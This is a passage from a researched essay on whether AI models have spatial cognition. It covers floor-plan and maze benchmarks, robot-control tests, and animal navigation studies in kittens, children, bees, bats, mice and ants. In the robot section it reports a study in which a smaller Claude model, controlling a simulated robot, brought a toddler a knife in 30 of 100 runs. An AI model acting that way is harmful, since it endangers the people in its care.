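| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 0.336 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 0.497 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 0.512 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 0.586 |
| People (12 apartments) | | 0.586 |

No model has a higher score than Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google announced on 28 October (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon*, 2026). The newer GPT-6.2 Astra is not on the leaderboard. The record has risen by about 0.04 a month. When Andon Labs launched the test, every model was about 90% accurate at counting rooms, and the weaker ones fell behind mainly at identifying which rooms connect. The better models are therefore better at combining views, an ability GPT-5 lacked.

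The models' tie with people is much less impressive than it looks, because people drew plans for only 12 of the 50 apartments, while the models' scores cover all 50. Nobody knows whether those 12 are typical. Petersson and colleagues say they gave the original task to "a human", so the baseline may come from a single person.

The human score is also low because of how the plans were scored. In the original study, every human plan had all the connections right, but the scoring program identified rooms by their rank in size, not by their function. If a person drew the kitchen slightly larger than the bedroom when it was really slightly smaller, the program treated each room as the other and marked the doors of both as wrong. Andon Labs appears to have kept this method, because a plan with every connection right should otherwise score close to 1. People could find their way around an apartment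 with such a plan, so 0.586 understates their ability.

The scoring program also accepts a plan that is rotated or mirrored. Accepting rotation is fair, since interior photographs seldom reveal which way is north. Accepting mirroring is harder to justify, because the photographs do show whether a door is to the left or right of a window, and a mirrored plan reverses every turn. A rat with a mirrored map of Tolman's sunburst maze would have run to the wrong side of the room. Blueprint-Bench 2 therefore tests whether a model can work out which rooms adjoin, but only loosely tests whether it can place them correctly.

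### A recent test that models fail

In November 2026, a test from Princeton's AI Lab produced very different results. The model sees four photographs of indoor scenes, three of them from the same place, and has to pick the odd one out. 杨 (2026) reported in *普林斯顿大学推出 SSoN 空间智能基准*, on the Chinese news site DoNews, that people got 83.3% right and the best model 39.7%. Most models scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Nearly 30% of the explanations that models gave for correct choices were unsound.

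This is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra's score of 89.6 on multiview reasoning. The article does not name the models Princeton tested, so they may not include the newest ones. Alternatively, the older benchmarks may contain regularities that models have learned to use and that a new test lacks. The scores alone are not enough to choose between these explanations.

The Princeton team also trained models specifically on this task, and the models' accuracy on rooms they had never seen almost doubled, which suggests the ability is at least partly learnable. But even double the best score would be 79.4%, still below the human score.

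### Whether more scale and training will be enough

Because the scores are rising, people who see spatial ability emerging usually conclude that nothing in the models' architecture prevents it, and they expect larger models and further training to close the remaining gaps.

The scores support the first conclusion for the abilities that the tests cover. Several general-purpose models now do well at working out from photographs how rooms connect, and one would be enough to refute the claim that no such model can. But models could still be limited in abilities that these tests leave out.

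The evidence that scale explains the improvement is weaker. Cai and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL at 3, 7 and 72 billion parameters, and the average scores were 12.8, 15.0 and 22.4. Making the model 24 times as large added less than ten points. If that trend continued, the largest model would have to grow about a billionfold to reach the human average. This is only a rough extrapolation, but it makes size alone an unlikely explanation for the gains between 2025 and 2026. Newer models do not always score higher either. On Blueprint-Bench 2, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.145, while its predecessor, Opus 4.7, scored 0.245.

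Further training is a better candidate, and the Princeton result directly supports it, but the kind of training matters a lot. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which does not separate general training from practice on spatial problems. If developers trained their models on thousands of floor plans, high scores would show that models can learn a task they practise, not that spatial ability emerges by itself. Andon Labs keeps most of its apartments private, which prevents models from memorising the answers but not from practising on similar apartments. If the training included moving around in simulated rooms, the scores would not be evidence about disembodied training.

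### The missing navigation

One objection to Cai and colleagues' framework is that it omits navigation, which is what animals evolved spatial cognition for. The six abilities do not include path integration, recognising landmarks or building a cognitive map, and the framework does not separate knowing a route from knowing a layout. If this objection is right, a model could do well on all six and still be unable to find its way around a building.

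This description of the framework goes too far. Cai and colleagues list navigation in large, changing environments under comprehensive reasoning, and their definition of perspective taking includes relating the viewer's own perspective to an outside one. They also scored models on route-planning questions from VSI-Bench, a benchmark based on 288 videos. But this gives the emergence view little support, because the route-planning questions were among the hardest for the models of 2025. On VSI-Bench's questions about routes and order of appearance, the best models trailed people by up to 68 points.

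The objection holds in a narrower form, because in a route-planning question someone else has already chosen the camera's path and the model never has to recover from a wrong turn. Rasheed and colleagues did include a test in which the model moves itself through simulated rooms. GPT-6 Astra reached its target 78% of the time, but they give no human score for comparison.

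## The view that learning from text, images and video is not enough

Some researchers doubt that models can gain an animal's grasp of space from text, images and video alone, even if the models keep improving at tests with photographs and floor plans. People often confuse two reasons for this doubt. The embodiment claim is that spatial cognition develops only in a system that moves about and learns what its own movements change. The structure claim is that spatial cognition depends on learning the three-dimensional structure of the world, which written language lacks.

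A film shot from a train window contains information about three-dimensional structure, because nearby fences move across the frame faster than distant hills. A system could learn from that film without choosing where to go, so someone can accept the structure claim and reject the embodiment claim.

In the introduction to SPACE, Ramakrishnan and colleagues cite Linda Smith and Michael Gasser, who argued in 2005 that intelligence grows out of an agent's physical interaction with its surroundings. SPACE itself claims only that spatial development "may be impaired" without a body. Even if it is impaired, a disembodied model could still have some spatial cognition.

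### World Labs and the structure of space

The best-known defender of the structure claim is Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who built the labelled image collection ImageNet. In *From Words to Worlds* (2025), Li calls language models "wordsmiths in the dark". Text is a one-dimensional sequence of words, while a room has three dimensions and its contents are subject to gravity. Developers also train models on images and video, but most models cut these into one- or two-dimensional sequences too. Li thinks this makes simple tasks needlessly hard, such as counting the different chairs in a short video. If a chair leaves the frame and comes back, the model has to recognize it as the same chair. A system that stored objects by their position in space would have much less trouble.

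Li proposes building world models, which generate a consistent three-dimensional world and predict how it will change after an action. In support, she wrote in November 2025 that the best existing models rarely beat chance at estimating distance, orientation and size, and that they could not navigate mazes or recognise shortcuts. This was too harsh about size, which GPT-5 could already estimate about as well as people. GPT-6 Astra's near-human scores on multiview questions have since weakened her case further, mainly by undermining her view that spatial ability needs a new kind of model. GPT-6 Astra may have learned three-dimensional structure from the images and video in its training, in which case its success is compatible with the structure claim.

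Li's approach does not require a model to have a body. She describes the internet's images and video as "abundant, accessible training material" and thinks the hard part is finding algorithms that extract spatial information from flat pictures. She would supplement the images and video with synthetic data, depth measurements and touch.

Li co-founded World Labs to build such models. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) sorts them by what they produce. A renderer produces pictures, a simulator produces the state of the world (what is where, and how it is moving), and a planner produces actions. A renderer can make a flawless aerial shot of a city whose buildings fall apart when someone tries to drive between them. World Labs expects the same knowledge of geometry and physics to serve all three purposes, so a model that can draw a cup from any angle should in principle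 be able to plan how to pick it up. If this conjecture is wrong, a model could learn a lot about structure from recordings and still be unable to use it to navigate.

World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a model that the company trained from scratch to work with text, images, video and 3D data. Atlas links each input image to a position in space and then generates what a camera would see from other positions. In one demonstration, it received a single ground-level photograph of a garden and produced an aerial view in which the garden was accurate but the rest was made up. Adding a second photograph corrected the cottage next door, and adding a third, of the main house, made the whole scene accurate. Producing an aerial view from ground-level photographs is close to what an allocentric map makes possible, and the company does not describe Atlas moving through a space during training.

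Atlas is therefore a working example of the structure claim without the embodiment claim. It is much weaker evidence that a model of this kind has spatial cognition. World Labs reports no test in which Atlas had to find a route. Users can also specify where each picture belongs in space, so Atlas doesn't have to work out how the camera had turned, which GPT-5 did very badly. Where Atlas has no photograph, it fills the gap with something plausible, which is useful to a film-maker but would mislead a navigator wherever the real layout was different.

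### Kittens, pushchairs and crawling

Most of the evidence for the embodiment claim comes from research on development. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein reared kittens in the dark and then put them in pairs in a lit carousel. One kitten in each pair, the active one, walked around freely, and its movements were mechanically transferred to a carrier holding the other, passive kitten. Both saw much the same things, but only the active kitten controlled what it saw. In later tests of behaviour that depends on sight, the active kittens stretched out their paws in time when lowered towards a surface and avoided an apparent drop under a sheet of glass, while the passive kittens did neither.

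Held and Hein's experiment often comes up in arguments about AI because a model that learns from video is in roughly the same position as the passive kitten. But the experiment tested whether kittens could match their movements to what they saw, not whether they could remember a place or find a route. The passive kittens also behaved normally after about two days of running free in a lit room. They may have mostly lacked calibration between eye and paw, which a model doesn't need to answer questions about a floor plan because it has no limbs to move.

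Nigel Foreman and colleagues came closer to spatial memory in 1990 with a version of the radial maze for children aged four to six. Eight positions in a room carried identical labels, and the child had to visit each one without going back to any. For five days the children trained in one of four ways:

- walking and choosing their own route
- riding in a pushchair with no say in the route
- riding in a pushchair and telling the experimenter where to go
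- walking to positions that the experimenter chose

The children who had chosen their own route did well in the later test, whether they had walked or ridden. Children the experimenter had led on foot did almost as well. Only the children who had ridden along a route they had not chosen did very poorly.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues cite this study as evidence that spatial development may suffer without embodiment. The study supports a narrower claim, because the children had been walking for years and the training lasted less than a week. The children who gave directions from the pushchair are the most relevant to AI, because a model that steers a simulated camera does much the same thing. Their success is a reason to let models choose their own routes during training, but not a reason to give them bodies. A second experiment, in which 52 six- and seven-year-olds collected hidden puzzle pieces,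 separately varied whether the children walked and whether they chose where to go. Children who had walked to the pieces did better, so choice may not be the only thing that matters.

Every subject in SPACE is a passive viewer, because the test begins with a walkthrough that someone else has planned. Adults still did well on its questions after watching one, so passive viewing was enough for them to learn a particular building. The embodiment claim therefore has to be about how people acquired the general ability to do this, which makes research on infants more relevant.

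*The role of locomotion in psychological development* (Anderson, Campos and colleagues, 2013) describes a "psychological revolution" when infants begin to move by themselves, usually in the second half of their first year. It includes changes in spatial cognition and memory. *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* (Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière, 2014) reviews the experiments behind this idea. Many use a hiding game in which an infant finds a toy in one place several times and then watches an adult hide it somewhere else. Young infants keep looking in the old place. At eight and a half months, infants who could crawl or had used a wheeled baby-walker made this mistake less often than infants of the same age who had never moved about on their own.

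Early maturity might cause both crawling and better searching. The baby-walker studies help address this concern, because walkers let infants move around before their muscles are ready. Most studies of locomotion and spatial cognition compare different children at a single age, and the few that follow children over time disagree. Oudgenoeg-Paz's laboratory found that children's spatial memory at four and six was predicted by how much they explored, but not by the age at which they started to move. *Locomotion Improves Children's Spatial Search*, a meta-analysis of 19 studies with 1,029 children, found that moving around mattered more for older children's searching than for younger children's. This doesn't fit well with the idea that spatial cognition simply begins when children learn to crawl.

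Rivière's laboratory tested toddlers with type 2 spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that causes severe muscle weakness, who had never crawled, walked or driven a powered wheelchair. In one experiment, the experimenter hid an object under one of several cups on a tray and turned the tray 180 degrees, so that remembering "the one on my left" would give the wrong answer. Twelve of these toddlers, with an average age of 30 months, found the object as well as healthy children of the same age. In a second experiment, fourteen toddlers with the disease did better than the healthy group at working out where an object had gone after the experimenter moved it out of sight. In a third, the toddlers with the disease were ahead in using the French for "in front of" and "behind".

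Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière conclude that moving by oneself is neither necessary nor sufficient for spatial skills to develop. They also warn that these children's brains may reach the same skills by an unusual path. The children seem to watch their surroundings very closely, and they use language to get adults to move things for them, much as Foreman's riders steered the pushchair. They could also sit up, look around and reach for the cups. Their success is good evidence that locomotion isn't necessary, but they still acted on the world in other ways. All their tasks also fitted on a table, so none tested whether they could find their way through a building.

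Studies of animal development also can't show what a different kind of learner needs. A frontier model can train on far more video than a kitten could see in its lifetime, and it learns by a different procedure. The evidence from kittens and children shows that acting helps a young brain, which learns from a small amount of experience. This makes the embodiment claim worth testing on models, but doesn't replace those tests.

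### Navigation without sight

People blind from birth learn how places relate without ever seeing an image or a video. In 1981 Barbara Landau, Henry Gleitman and Elizabeth Spelke reported that a blind girl of two and a half could take a novel shortcut, although one child is a very small sample. After she had learned the paths from one object to each of several others, they asked her to go directly between two of those others. She could work out the new direction, which required combining the lengths of the known paths with the angle between them. In 1993 Jack Loomis and colleagues led blind and blindfolded adults along routes and then asked them to return straight to the start. Nobody did very well, but the people who had never seen were not consistently worse than those who had.

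In 2023, Erik Wijmans and colleagues reported an artificial parallel in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*. They trained small neural networks by trial and error to reach given coordinates inside simulated buildings. Although these agents could sense only their own movement, they reached the goal about 95% of the time in buildings that were new to them, and they took shortcuts. The researchers could also reconstruct rough maps of the buildings from the agents' memory. This and several other studies show that spatial representations can arise in networks trained specifically to navigate, but they don't show that the same happens in models trained on text.

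These results show that a learner can acquire spatial knowledge without pictures, but not that it can do so without acting. The blind girl walked and the agents moved, and both got most of their information from movement. If anything, the results favour the embodiment claim, since movement without pictures was enough. Frontier models instead learn from pictures without movement. The agents also show that the body need not be physical, so any reasonable embodiment claim has to allow for acting in a simulation.

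### Language models in control of a robot

If acting with a body were essential in training, a model that had learned only from recordings should perform very poorly when first given a body. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gives general-purpose models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks include carrying a box to a shelf, playing a tune on a toy piano and walking to a goal. The model gets five practice episodes per task and keeps only the notes and code it has written. It is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

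GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. In the navigation episodes, all the models got the robot to its goal every time and never disturbed a package. They did much worse at handling household objects. In 90 attempts between them, the models got five dishes into the dishwasher rack and no laundry into the washing machine.

These results count against the idea that a general-purpose model cannot control a body. They are much weaker evidence on whether a model needs a body during training, because OpenAI has not published what it trained GPT-6.2 Astra on, and the training may have included robots or simulated rooms. The five practice episodes also gave each model some experience of acting before the test. The failures are also hard to interpret, because getting a wet shirt into a drum takes dexterity as well as a sense of where things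 are.

The walking result depends on what connects the model to the robot's legs. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in July, tested older models on the same type of humanoid. When the models had to control the joints themselves, none of them ever got the robot to stand up from the floor. They did much better on a four-legged robot with a ready-made walking controller, which needed only commands for speed and turning. Reaching a goal with such a controller tests steering but not learning to walk.

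Berman and colleagues describe the models they tested as general-purpose chat models "with no robotics training". On a good run, such a model could steer the four-legged robot slowly through a maze. But the models repeatedly failed when they had to remember a layout or keep track of the robot's position. None of them managed to take the real robot once around an office corridor using vision alone.

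The researchers tried four aids on the navigation tasks, and the most helpful was a compass that gave the model the robot's heading. It raised the score of every model they tried it with. An animal gets this information from its inner ear and muscles as it moves. Part of what a body contributes may therefore be a signal of how the animal has turned, which an experimenter can supply as a number during the test. The models benefited from this signal without any earlier experience of moving around.

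Models' ability to handle objects has improved quickly since then. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that GPT-6 Astra briefly ranked first on a robot-control benchmark, ahead of models built specifically for robots, although it had to pause for seconds at a time between movements. But a model that responds well to a written description of a situation may still act badly in it. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, tested five recent Claude models on the same everyday situations, both in writing and in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written version, but with the robot they often failed to understand where they were or what was around them. The smaller Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers had designed the situations to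 provoke failures, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

### What would refute each claim

A single counterexample would refute the embodiment claim in its strict form. A developer would have to train a model entirely on recordings, with no robots, video games or simulated rooms for it to act in, and publish a full list of its training data. The model would then have to watch a roundabout route through an unfamiliar building and, with no practice runs, take a novel shortcut about as reliably as an animal with comparable experience. The experimenter would also have to rule out non-spatial cues. No frontier model can currently serve as this counterexample, however well it scores, because developers of frontier models do not publish their training data in that detail.

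Held and Hein's design would test the weaker claim, that development suffers without action. Researchers would train two identical models on the same footage, with one choosing where the camera goes and the other only receiving the recording. If the passive model did as well on spatial tests, acting would have made no difference to that kind of learner.

The structure claim is harder to test, because no result could refute it if every model that passes a spatial test counts as having learned three-dimensional structure. It therefore has to be a claim about what goes into a model. The part about language would be refuted if a model trained only on text could read descriptions of walks through a town and then give correct directions between places that no description had connected. GPT-5.4's near-perfect tracking of particles on a board doesn't refute it, because GPT-5.4 also takes images and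 the text stated every movement. Li's further claim, that spatial intelligence needs a new kind of model, would be refuted if an ordinary vision-language model matched systems like Atlas at predicting unseen views and could also navigate the places it had predicted.

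## The view that existing tests support neither verdict

Both verdicts on current models, "not yet" and "emerging", depend on a spatial test score meaning roughly the same thing for a model as for a person or a rat. Comparative psychologists, who study the abilities of different species, have good reason to doubt that it does. In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) argue that a test built for one kind of subject can miss an ability that another kind has, or seem to show one that it lacks. Their paper is about AI in general, but its argument leads to a third position on spatial cognition, that the scores so far justify neither verdict.

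### A clever horse and some distracted dogs

In the early 1900s a German horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was usually right only when he could see a questioner who knew the answer. Without realising it, questioners tensed and relaxed slightly as the taps reached the right number, and Hans had learned to stop when they did.

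Voudouris and colleagues see a parallel in image-recognition networks. Some of these networks identify objects more accurately than people do but fail on pictures altered so slightly that a person sees no difference. The networks rely mostly on superficial features such as texture, so their high scores made their vision seem more like ours than it was.

Conversely, an animal can fail a test of an ability it has. Dogs seem to have done this with object permanence, the ability to keep track of an object that is out of sight. In one test, an experimenter puts a treat in a small container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the treat there and shows the dog that the container is now empty. A dog that has followed the treat should look behind the screen. Dogs often don't, and early researchers concluded that they lacked object permanence. Later work found that the container distracted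 them, so they followed it and forgot the treat. Several other kinds of test now suggest that dogs do have object permanence.

Language models can have a similar problem with sums. Software cuts text into chunks called tokens before the model receives it, and a common number such as 100 may be a single token. In a sum like 100100100 + 999999, the tokens may not line up with the columns a person would add. Models do much better when researchers reduce this mismatch. The text grids in SPACE could in principle have the same problem, although GPT-4o read single grids well.

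### What a fair comparison requires

In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction between competence and performance to comparisons of people with machines. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, summarise his point that a score may not reflect the underlying ability, because experimenters give the task to people and machines in different ways. They also cite Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank, who showed that a task's incidental demands can hide a model's ability.

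A fair comparison would therefore give both subjects similar information, practice and opportunity to respond. This is sometimes impossible, since a rat can't read instructions and a model can't be hungry. The experimenter must then check separately that each subject could meet the task's incidental demands, as water-maze researchers do with visible-platform trials.

By this standard, GPT-4o's low score for novel shortcuts in SPACE is hard to interpret, because the model had less experience of the route than Tolman's rats and little room to reason. In Blueprint-Bench 2, the models had far more apartments to learn from than people did, which could favour the models. These differences do not show that the verdict drawn from either test is wrong, but they leave each score with more than one plausible explanation.

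### How an animal can take a shortcut without a map

Comparing a model with an animal, even on a perfectly matched test, requires knowing what ability the animal has, and researchers still disagree about whether animals have cognitive maps. The classic evidence that they do is the sunburst maze, but Duvelle and Grieves gathered 47 experiments from 13 published studies, including the original, and found an above-chance preference for the shortcut in only 17% of them. Animals more often preferred a path right next to the blocked runway (32%) or showed no preference (26%).

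In *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps?*, Bennett (1996) reviewed claims about insects, birds, rodents, primates and people, and argued that nobody had conclusively shown a cognitive map in any of them. A wild animal that seems to take a new shortcut might have taken it before anyone was watching. Alternatively, an animal might be using path integration, or it might recognise a familiar landmark from a new angle, head for it, and then find the goal in its usual way.

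Bennett applies the landmark explanation to a chimpanzee experiment that Emil Menzel reported in 1973. Someone carried chimpanzees around a familiar enclosure while an experimenter hid food. When released, the chimpanzees took direct routes to the food instead of retracing the experimenter's path. This shows an impressive memory for places, but the chimpanzees could have walked towards a tree they knew to be near the food.

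An animal could also rely on stored views. In a model Cartwright and Collett published in 1983, an animal remembers panoramic snapshots, each paired with a vector that gives the direction and distance to a goal. It finds the snapshot that best matches what it sees and follows the paired direction. By adding two of these vectors, it can take a route it has never travelled.

An animal that remembers the results of path integration can use them for more than getting home. Suppose a woman knows that the bakery is 300 metres east of her home and the station 400 metres north of it. Subtracting the first vector from the second gives the route from the bakery to the station, which is 300 metres west and 400 metres north, or 500 metres in a straight line. She can walk it without ever having pictured the town as a whole.

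Bouchekioua, Blaisdell and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial inference without a cognitive map*, consider path integration the hardest rival explanation to exclude, and they know of only three studies that have done so. In one, William Roberts and colleagues (2007) used a covered, plus-shaped maze with a distinctive box at the end of each arm. Rats first travelled between boxes A, B and D. One group then learned to go from B to C. For the test, the experimenters closed the inner alleys, put each rat in D and opened two new outer alleys, one of which led to C. No rat had travelled between D and C, so no single journey could have supplied the direction. The rats that had been from B to C chose the correct alley, but the control rats, which had eaten in C without ever walking there from B, did not. The correct choice was a right turn, while the B-to-C training had rewarded left turns, so a turning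 habit doesn't explain their success either.

Bouchekioua and colleagues nevertheless think the rats managed without a map. In their model, a rat remembers the vector from D to B and the vector from B to C, and joins them because they share B. Repeating this step could link any two familiar places. *Unpacking the navigation toolbox*, a review of research on many species, describes a similar "vector map" as an intermediate case, with several fixed points but no common frame for the whole space. The dispute is partly about definitions. A rat with linked vectors arguably has a cognitive map if the term covers any representation of how places relate that supports new routes from wherever the animal is.

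### The argument over honeybees

In 1986 James Gould reported that honeybees could fly directly between two feeding sites by a route new to them, and concluded that they had maps. According to Bennett, several groups then failed to reproduce the result, or reproduced it only when the bees could see prominent landmarks on the far side of the gap.

Randolf Menzel was one of the sceptics. He and his colleagues claimed in the title of a 1990 paper that their results disproved map-like orientation in honeybees, but he later became a leading defender of the view that bees navigate by a map. *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* describes the type of experiment his case rests on. Researchers catch a bee as it is about to leave a feeder for the hive, carry it in a dark box to another part of the area it has explored, and track it by radar after releasing it. The bee first flies the direction and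 distance that would have taken it home from the feeder. It then searches for a while, and finally flies straight for several hundred metres, either to the hive or to the feeder and then the hive. It cannot see either place from where the straight flight begins.

A critic could reply that the bee had recognised something on the ground and recalled a homeward vector stored with it. Bees measure such directions against the sun and use an internal clock to correct for its movement, so disrupting the clock should make the vector point the wrong way. Researchers anaesthetised bees for six hours, which slowed or stopped their clocks. *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees* reports that the bees first flew too far east after release, as expected if they had misjudged direction from the sun. Yet they got home as well as untreated bees. The skyline in the test area was almost flat, so distant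 hills are unlikely to have guided them.

This result counts strongly against the idea that bees use vectors tied to the sun. It bears much less on the possibility that they recognise successive stretches of ground and follow them home, because that requires no sun compass. Cruse and Wehner (2011), in *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, had already built an artificial neural network that combines path integration with separate landmark memories, and argued that insects need nothing more. Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, later found that bumblebees can store several path-integration vectors in long-term memory and recall them at a familiar place. They describe the existence of a cognitive map in insects as "highly contentious".

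### Wild fruit bats

The evidence from bats is stronger, mainly because researchers have tracked so many bats for so long. For *Cognitive map-based navigation in wild bats* (2020), Toledo, Shohami and colleagues fitted 172 Egyptian fruit bats in Israel's Hula Valley with tiny radio tags. They located each bat from nanosecond differences in when its signal reached a network of receivers. Over four years they recorded more than 18 million positions on 3,449 bat-nights. They also mapped every fruit tree in the study area, about 880 square kilometres, according to the university's announcement, *Movement ecology bears fruits* (2020).

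The bats in Shohami's *How does the bat find the tree?* (2021) flew almost straight over distances of up to 23 kilometres. They flew just as straight between places that, as far as the records showed, they had previously reached only from elsewhere. Shohami explains that a bat using a rival strategy would behave differently. A bat searching at random would wander, one following a chain of landmarks would probably zigzag, and one guided by the sight or smell of a tree would have to be close enough to detect it.

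Bennett's worry about novelty still applies, because nobody knows where the bats flew before they were tagged. One bat made a new direct flight more than five months after tracking began, which makes an unrecorded earlier trip less likely but still possible. The bats might also have steered by distant hills or lights. Toledo and colleagues say that their results are "consistent with" map-like navigation, which is a more careful claim than the one in the announcement.

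*Acoustic cognitive map–based navigation in echolocating bats* (Goldshtein, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a different kind of bat, moved to new release points, could navigate for several kilometres using only echolocation. Useful echoes come from nearby objects, so these bats couldn't have headed for a distant landmark. They could still have recognised each place along the way by its echoes and recalled a direction there, much as in the stored-view model.

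### Mice, ants and the same test

Laboratory experiments allow tighter control. Xu, Girardi-Schappo and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice*, hid food in one of 100 holes in the floor of a round arena 120 centimetres across. They washed and rotated the floor between trials to remove scent trails, and spread crumbs of the same food beneath it to mask the smell of the reward. Each mouse entered directly from its home cage. When the entrance stayed in the same place, the mice took an average of 255 seconds to find the food on the first trial and 7 seconds on the last.

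When the experimenters moved the entrance, for instance to the opposite side, the mice ignored the pictures on the walls and searched where the food would have been relative to the new entrance. They could also learn the task in complete darkness. They had evidently learned the food's direction and distance from the entrance by path integration.

Xu and colleagues then trained eight mice to find food at site A and afterwards at site B, always starting from the same door. On a final trial with no food at either site, five of the eight went to B and then on to A. The researchers call this a novel shortcut and take it as evidence of a cognitive map. But three of those five had sometimes gone directly from A to B while learning the second site. For those three, the trip from B to A was new only in direction, so only two mice took a clearly new route. In a version with the entrance rotated 180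 degrees, mice went to the places corresponding to B and then A, which shows that they were navigating relative to the door.

Three weeks after the mouse study appeared, *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* (Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) reported a very similar experiment. Ants walked from the nest to feeder A along one narrow channel and to feeder B along another, 45 degrees apart. The channel walls hid the landscape but left a strip of sky visible, which the ants needed for their compass. The experimenters then removed the food and opened a new channel running past A in the direction of B. Of 60 ants, 40 headed towards B before making their first U-turn. Of the ants that had learned only feeder A, eight went left and nine went right.

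Mice and ants each learned two food sites from a fixed home, without using landmarks, and many of them then headed from one site towards the other. Xu and colleagues conclude that mice have a cognitive map, whereas Voegeli and colleagues conclude that ants can do this with path integration alone. Subtracting one remembered vector from another would explain both results, so a novel shortcut of this kind cannot by itself show that an animal or a model has anything more than remembered vectors.

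### Three meanings of "as good as a rat"

The claim that a model navigates as well as a rat can mean that it succeeds as often, that it makes the same mistakes, or that it works in the same way. Ying and colleagues similarly distinguish "human-level" AI, which matches people's accuracy, from "human-like" AI, which also shares their errors and uncertainty. They add that a system can produce human-like judgements through internal processes unlike a person's.

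A model can match or outperform an animal on a spatial task while making very different mistakes. GPT-5.4 tracked particles almost without error over long sequences of movements, whereas an animal's path integration drifts. A model that always took the shortcut in the sunburst maze would outperform rats but behave quite unlike them, since most groups of rats don't prefer that path.

A subject's mistakes are often better evidence of how it navigates than its successes are. Seeing only a narrow strip of sky distorts an ant's compass by amounts that researchers had already measured. Voegeli and colleagues used those measurements to predict where each ant would mistakenly look for feeder B, and the ants concentrated their searches nearer to the predicted spot than to the real location. This is good evidence that they were using a sky compass and remembered distances. But two systems can make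 the same errors through different mechanisms, as a program trained to copy records of rats' choices would make the rats' mistakes without navigating.

Two subjects can also use the same mechanism but perform differently. Duvelle and Grieves note that albino rats generally see less sharply than pigmented ones. Albino rats could therefore do worse in a maze that depends on distant landmarks, even if both strains remember places the same way.

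Researchers can already test whether models and animals succeed equally well by giving both the same task and scoring it the same way. To compare mistakes, they would have to record which wrong paths each subject took, because an average score doesn't include that information. They can't yet test whether models and animals share a mechanism, because they don't agree on whether a rat uses a map or a chain of vectors.

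### Whether this much caution makes the question untestable

Someone might object that nothing could ever meet this standard, because a sceptic can always imagine another simple strategy behind a success, and an enthusiast can blame any failure on the interface. Bennett even recommended that researchers stop using the term "cognitive map", because for at least 15 years experimenters had failed to exclude the simpler explanations.

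Animal researchers still made progress by choosing a specific rival explanation and designing an experiment in which it predicted a different result. Pfungst did this when he had people question Hans without knowing the answers. The clock-shift experiment tested whether bees were relying on sun-based vectors, and the moved-entrance experiment tested whether mice were relying on wall pictures.

Aaron Blaisdell and Robert Cook did it for path integration in 2005, in another of the three studies that Bouchekioua and colleagues accept. Pigeons searched for food hidden in one of 16 cups. They first learned that food lay between two landmarks, L and T, and then that it lay in a different position relative to T alone. The landmarks and food moved around the arena from trial to trial, so the pigeons could rely only on their positions relative to each other. In the test, the pigeons saw only L. They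 searched most often at the spot reached by going from L to where T would have been, and from there to where food had lain relative to T alone. They had never experienced L together with food in that position, so they couldn't have learned the vector from L to the food by travelling it.

*Higher-Order Conditioning in the Spatial Domain* draws from these lessons four conditions for a test of novel routes. The animal must succeed on its first attempt, without repeating a rewarded response, without any cue it has learned to associate with the goal, and in a way that simple path integration cannot explain. In 1996 Bennett found no study that ruled out both path integration and familiar landmarks. The later experiments have narrowed the dispute without ending it. Many researchers now ask whether linked vectors amount to a map, while few still ask whether rats only repeat practised turns.

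The same approach works for models, and it shows that "neither verdict" is too strong for some individual results. Ramakrishnan and colleagues' comprehension check ruled out one rival explanation for GPT-4o's failure on the direction questions, namely that it couldn't read the text grids. The failure is therefore good evidence that GPT-4o could not assemble a layout from pieces it could read, though it is weak evidence about other models from 2024 and weaker still about those from 2026.

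## How language models score on tests built for rodents and other animals

*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, April 2026) turned nine standard laboratory tests for rats and mice into text and gave them to thirteen language models. The best of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, scored 86.7%, compared with an estimated 78.9% for rodents. Unlike SPACE, CheeseBench puts figures for animals next to the models' scores, but it is unclear whether those figures can support the comparison.

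### Nine rodent tests in text

| Test | What the subject has to do | Rodent estimate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Morris water maze | Reach a platform in a round pool | 85 |
| Barnes maze | Find the one escape hole among decoys | 80 |
| Star maze | Reach the goal arm of a five-armed maze | 80 |
| T-maze | Choose the correct arm at a junction | 80 |
| Radial arm maze | Empty the four baited arms out of eight without re-entering any | 70 |
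| Delayed non-match to sample | After a pause, choose the option that differs from the one just shown | 80 |
| Operant chamber | Press the correct one of two levers | 90 |
| Shuttle box | Cross to the other compartment when a signal warns of punishment | 70 |
| Place preference | Stay in the chamber paired with a reward | 75 |

The first five tests are mazes. The other four mostly measure short-term memory or learning from reward and punishment, so the average over all nine is not a score for spatial cognition.

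Bugaud uses the same prompt for every test. It describes the model as an agent in a behavioural experiment, instructs it to collect as much reward as it can, and gives general advice, such as to repeat what brings reward and to keep track of position. The prompt never states the goal of the particular test, so the model has to find out, much as a rat does, that it should look for a platform or press a lever.

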